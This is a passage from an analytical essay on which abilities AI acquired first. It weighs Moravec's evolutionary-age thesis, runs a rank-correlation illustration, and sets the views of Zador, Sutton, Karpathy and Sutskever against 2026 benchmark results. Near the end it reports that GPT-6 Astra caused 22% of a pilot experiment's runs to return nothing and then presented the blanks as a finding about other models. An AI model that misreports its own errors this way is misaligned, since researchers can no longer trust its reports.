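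Mathematical research has since become a large exception. In October, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's most expensive plan. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that human experts had left open, and it produced results on roughly 9% of them.

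The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran all 175,187 files through Lean's checker and used a second, independently written checker on everything the main theorems depend on. Neither checker found an error.

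This result is less open than most to the charge that it was picked afterwards because it suited machines. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky added that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

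The October results, however, are a better test of Narayanan's claim about replacing experts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

His claim holds up better where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

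Epoch AI found something similar when it gave models its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the best models met 65% of the graders' criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but none of the six models tested at that time met the standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These tasks overlap with the art and management that Erdil expected machines to take over early, and his forecasts in those areas have so far been less accurate than in mathematics.

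Narayanan had suggested a reason for this kind of gap. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get immediate feedback on which were good. Mathematics now has a similar advantage to chess because Lean can accept or reject a proof. Narayanan was too pessimistic about scientific research overall, but his explanation fits the results well.

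Ease of checking fits the AI record better than evolutionary age does. People have proved theorems and argued about philosophy for only a few thousand years, and there is no obvious reason to think natural selection prepared them much better for one than for the other. Yet machines are far better at proving theorems than at philosophy. Ease of checking also helps explain why robots could run before they could do housework, which is harder to score.

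### Ranking five abilities

Nobody seems to have published a statistical comparison of evolutionary age with the order of AI's achievements. The calculation below is only an illustration and uses the dates given earlier. It ranks five abilities by evolutionary age, from youngest to oldest, and by when machines acquired them, then measures how well the two rankings agree.

| Ability | Rank by age (1 = youngest) | Rank in AI (1 = first) | Difference, d | d² |
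|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Language | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dexterous manipulation | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Vision | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Locomotion | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n abilities it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1).

Here Σd² is 10 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5, a moderate correlation. This is weak support for the view that machines acquire younger abilities first, because 27 of the 120 possible orders of five abilities would agree with the age ranking at least this well. A random order would therefore do so about 23% of the time.

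Manipulation still belongs in last place. In April, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) noted that no system could crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. In September, Figure's robots failed at 44% of much simpler chores. The order of the other abilities is easier to dispute.

Locomotion comes after language if the standard is a humanoid that can run a long race by itself, but before it if the standard is ANYmal, which could run and get up after a fall in 2019. Vision comes second only if naming objects in photographs is enough. On the basic visual puzzles in *BabyVision* (2026), the best model scored about 20% below six-year-olds. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) found that models were weak at things infants grasp early, such as that objects continue to exist when hidden, and that larger models were no better. If machines have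 to match children at this kind of seeing, vision might belong after locomotion. And chess arguably shouldn't be in the table, since natural selection never worked on it. The result depends heavily on these decisions:

| Choice | Correlation | Chance that a random order would agree at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| All five, as above | 0.5 | 23% |
| Locomotion before language | 0.2 | 39% |
| Vision after locomotion | 0.6 | 18% |
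| Chess left out | 0 | 54% |
| Chess left out, locomotion before language | −0.6 | 83% |

None of these comes close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With five abilities, only a perfect match or a single swap between neighbours would reach it, and with four, only a perfect match would. A correlation of 0.5 would need about 13 abilities to reach it. The abilities would also have to be independent, and vision and language are not fully independent because both advanced when researchers began to train large neural networks on graphics processors.

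The calculation also tests age, as Moravec's argument requires, rather than how long each step took. A ranking by duration would be even less reliable, because the estimates for human hands and image-forming eyes overlap, and the duration of a hard step is a poor measure of its difficulty.

Adding more abilities would not help if someone chose them by hand, because the result depends on the choice. Suppose we add arithmetic, a recent ability that machines mastered early, and smell, an ancient one in which machines are still far behind dogs. If smell comes last in the AI order, the correlation rises to 0.79, which a random order would match only about 2% of the time. If we instead add temperature control and predicting hit songs, the correlation falls to −0.25. Both lists have seven entries, all reasonable things to ask of a machine.

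A fair test would need a long list of tasks, chosen by someone who didn't know how well AI had done on them. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes a study that tracked AI's progress on thousands of real-world tasks, so collecting the AI data is feasible. Assigning each task an evolutionary age would be harder, because most tasks combine abilities that evolved at different times. Preparing an invoice, for example, takes language, arithmetic, eyesight and some idea of what the customer will accept, and researchers would have to decide which of these to date.

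## 2025 to 2026: whether a machine that began with language lacks the hard part

Machines without bodies became fluent, which refuted Brooks's prerequisite claim as it applied to language. But he had written of "true intelligence", and several prominent researchers still think that machines built from text lack the larger part of it. They think people share this missing part with other animals. If they are right, the lack should show most in open-ended work, where nobody can specify in advance what a good result looks like.

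### Building the squirrel first

Zador, Escola and colleagues stated this view in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), soon after chatbots became popular. The 27 researchers, who included Yann LeCun, quoted Moravec on the sensorimotor knowledge beneath abstract thought. They inferred that most of the work of building general AI is matching animals' perception and movement, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be considerably smaller.

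Zador and colleagues proposed measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes if its behaviour can't be distinguished from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and finally primates. Zador and colleagues thought it might be straightforward to adapt one artificial species into another, or even into a human, because real animals quickly evolve new skills when their surroundings change and so probably share a common core.

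This is Brooks's 1987 programme with a clearer standard of success and the same weak point. Evolution can turn one animal into another quickly because it starts with a working animal. Its speed doesn't show how much work engineers would need to get from an artificial squirrel to an artificial lawyer. Nobody has built the squirrel, so nobody has been able to test the claim that the last step is short. The standard is also odd for engineers, because a robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail it, much as GPT-4o lost Turing tests by writing too well.

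One of their examples is less convincing now. They wrote that a self-driving car would not recognise the danger of a crate falling off a truck unless it had seen such accidents, and that it might try to avoid an empty plastic bag no matter what. Waymo's cars now have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Perhaps the cars have learned to cope with crates and bags, or perhaps safe driving requires less understanding than Zador and colleagues supposed.

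Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, also chose the squirrel as his example. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. "The language part is just a small veneer on the surface", he said. He put less weight than Zador and colleagues on jumping through trees. He was impressed that a squirrel learns all its life without a teacher, by trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting.

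### Learning from what happens

Sutton objects that language models learn from the wrong thing. Text shows a model what a person said in a given situation, which in his view teaches it to predict people, who understand the world, rather than what the world will do. The network also normally stays fixed after training, so a model can respond to a surprise but won't be permanently changed by it. He thinks this matters because the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything beforehand. For example, a new employee has to find out what a particular client likes, and no training set contains the answer.

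Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented, is a way for a distant goal to guide each step of this kind of learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of the total reward it can expect from situation s onwards. After each action it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards, as it did for the walking robots. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, so the learner raises V(s) and becomes more likely to repeat the action. A chess program that captures a piece has not won anything yet. But if its estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, δ is about 0.1, and it can learn from the capture without waiting for the end of the game. Sutton thinks that someone who spends ten years building a company learns from signs of progress in much the same way.

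He expects machines that learn like this to overtake those trained on text. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods based on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that can use more computation. The usual example is Go, where Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo, which had started from games played by people.

Patel objected that people learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Yet squirrels also learn by trial and error, so even if imitation is a small mechanism, it has to account for everything that people can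 do and squirrels can't.

Sutton conceded that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him. He also conceded that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning, while the physical world "has to be learned". Because he made this exception a year earlier, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't count against him.

### Ghosts instead of animals

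Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, replied within a week in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He doubts that animals learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement-learning program does. He thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest is a modest adjustment to something powerful that evolution had already supplied.

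Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on internet text, which gives it a starting point for learning by trial and error. Karpathy calls this training "our crappy evolution" and likens the result to a ghost, an imperfect replica made from human documents. These ghosts may gradually become more like animals, or they may stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still be extremely useful. AlphaZero didn't change his mind, because Go is a small closed world with fixed rules.

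Karpathy's own experience is better evidence than the zebra. At OpenAI he worked on Universe, a project that tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that pressed keys at random almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, he said that people now train such agents on top of language models, and that "you have to get the language model first". This kind of action therefore depended on language, the reverse of what Brooks expected. But web pages are mostly text, so language may help much less with climbing a tree. Web data likewise did little to improve how π0.5 handled familiar objects.

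Patel pressed Karpathy on the comparison with evolution. Like Erdil, Patel reasoned that because the genome is small, evolution supplied a way of learning, whereas text supplies knowledge. Karpathy largely accepted this but thought that training on text does both. The network memorises facts and also develops general methods, including the ability to pick up a pattern from its instructions without any change to the network. He suspected that the memorised facts sometimes get in the way. When he was writing nanochat, an 8,000-line program that builds a simple chatbot, coding models kept trying to add a standard component for coordinating processors that he had deliberately replaced with his own.

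At that time Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to make agents that could work like an employee or intern. Existing agents were poor at using computers and could not retain what someone told them. People seem to turn some of the day's events into lasting memories during sleep, and models had no equivalent. He also doubted that anyone had replicated some very ancient parts of the brain, such as those behind emotion and instinct. Karpathy and Sutton therefore agreed about much of what was missing but disagreed about whether engineers could add it to a machine that started with text. Karpathy put his own chance of being wrong at 10% or more.

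### How long did the squirrel take?

In the same interview, Karpathy and Patel judged difficulty by evolutionary time and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Brooks. Karpathy noted that bacteria existed for about two billion years before anything more complex appeared, which suggested that this step was hard. Animals have existed for only a few hundred million years, so he thought intelligence might be "not too tricky" by comparison, though he was still surprised that it had evolved. Patel suggested that squirrel-level intelligence appeared almost as soon as there was enough oxygen, about 600 million years ago, so the method behind it might be quite simple.

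If both Patel and Sutton were right, general AI should be fairly easy, because squirrel-level intelligence would be most of what it requires and evolution would have produced that quickly. But Patel's date is far too early. Cambrian animals had eyes and fairly simple nervous systems, mammals came roughly 300 million years later, and squirrels came later still. Brooks got a long duration by counting from the first cells, while Patel got a short one by stopping long before squirrels existed. The long period of bacterial life that Karpathy cited could equally have been a delay until the planet changed. His argument was stronger when he turned from durations to the separate origins of intelligence and mentioned ravens.

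### Old skills and new ones

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used evolutionary dates for a different purpose: to ask why people learn so much better than machines. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because whatever made her learn so quickly will help with other things.

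People may learn quickly because they inherit a head start. Sutskever thinks this is plausible for seeing, hearing and moving, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but relies on vision that was probably good enough for driving by age five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn both quickly and reliably, so he concludes that they must have a better general method of learning than current AI, one that engineers could presumably find too.

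This argument uses the evolutionary record more cautiously than the duration rule does. It requires only that an ability be too recent for selection to have shaped it. Dates alone can establish this for programming, without our knowing how long any evolutionary step took or how improbable it was. They are less helpful for language, which Sutskever also included, because language is old enough that children may well inherit machinery for learning it, as Pinker believed. Sutskever put more weight on mathematics and coding.

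Even for programming, some of the speed with which people learn could come from older abilities, such as planning a route or following a sentence. The figure of 100 hours also leaves out a student's many years of other experience. Sutskever answers that a 15-year-old has taken in only a tiny fraction as much data as a model, yet understands what she knows more deeply. That seems right for text but is less clear once we count everything she has seen and done.

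A general method of learning could be ancient. If squirrels have it too, Sutskever's argument supports Sutton's, because machines would then lack something old, even if it has little to do with sight or movement. Sutskever partly made this point when he talked about emotion. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions, which people inherited mostly from earlier mammals, help indicate how well things are going, as V does in temporal-difference learning. He thought a model might learn an equivalent from text but was not sure.

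One half-remembered patient is weak evidence, but the case suggests that a person can lose good judgement and still speak fluently, which is roughly the combination Sutton would expect in a language model.

### Open-ended work in late 2026

If an older layer of intelligence is necessary, models that began with text should do well at closed problems but stop improving at open-ended ones. If text is a workable substitute for evolution, they should keep improving at both, though perhaps unevenly.

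AI's rapid progress in science extends beyond the mathematical results that Narayanan did not foresee. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These achievements seem to count against the view of Zador and colleagues, who expected most of the work to lie in perception and movement. But theoretical physics is close to mathematics, so Sutton could reasonably extend his exemption to it.

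A harder result for Sutton comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out how to solve them. This is the kind of trial and error he values. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%, and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions, and that the foundation does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Neither point undermines the comparison with people. Sutton's best reply is that the model adapted only for the length of a game, with its network unchanged, and that a small digital world is not much like a forest.

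The clearest change of mind concerns software. In October 2025 Karpathy found coding agents "not net useful" for nanochat. By June 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5, he was writing that working software increasingly "comes out on a tap" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He listed giant research projects among the things people could now ask for. He seems to have kept his general picture. According to anonymous notes that share the title of his essay, *Animals vs Ghosts*, he repeated the distinction in a 2026 talk at Sequoia, an investment firm.

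Models have also become better at using computers, one of the weaknesses he had listed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes.

Paid remote work is closer to what employers care about. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% that month. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. The model still fails most of the projects, but such a large rise in about a year suggests that progress has not stalled.

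The remaining failures fit Sutton's view better. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, although its own set-up had caused them. A researcher who learns from what happens should have found the blanks suspicious. However, inexperienced human researchers sometimes make the same mistake, despite having the whole animal inheritance.

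In another of the tests, Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style but still designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. Models generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. But this boundary is also moving. Models had failed every task in the first such trial, the previous February. Epoch has now dropped a simple chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff partly automate that step.

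Fable 5.2 later came closer to the employee standard that Hong applied, but did not meet it on any task. Mollick (2026), who tried the model before its release, reached a similar judgement in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defined artificial general intelligence as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which excludes physical work, and said that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. He found that it still fell well behind people in important areas, but that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts and were harder to describe.

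### What would count against each view

None of the four positions is immune to evidence, although their supporters might dispute where to draw the line:

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Zador and colleagues: most of the work lies in matching animals | Machines do open-ended professional work reliably while robots still move and handle things worse than animals do |
| Sutton: machines should learn from experience, not from people | Systems that start with text stay ahead of systems that learn only from experience, given similar computation |
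| Karpathy: text can stand in for evolution | Systems that start with text stop improving, while one that starts with no human data learns varied work in the real world |
| Sutskever: people have a better general method of learning | Larger versions of today's models learn new skills from as few examples as people need |

The evidence counts most against Zador and colleagues' view. Machines have come close to professional standards in several kinds of office work, while household robots are still unreliable at simple chores. The view could become more plausible again if progress in office work stalled before machines became reliable at it, and resumed only once robots had caught up with animals.

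Sutton's view is harder to judge because current systems no longer fit his description neatly. Developers now train language models extensively by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, so the models learn from the results of their own actions before release. They are still weak at tasks that a program can't check. A lack of good feedback during training might explain that weakness, and so might their inability to learn after release.

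A long trial in one workplace could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give a model and a new employee the same job for a year, with the same corrections from the same manager, and let the model keep notes but not change its network. If the model improved as much as the person, the kind of learning Sutton describes would not be essential. If it started out capable but barely improved over the year, even after developers had greatly improved its training, Sutton would have a strong case that machines lack an ability that all squirrels have.
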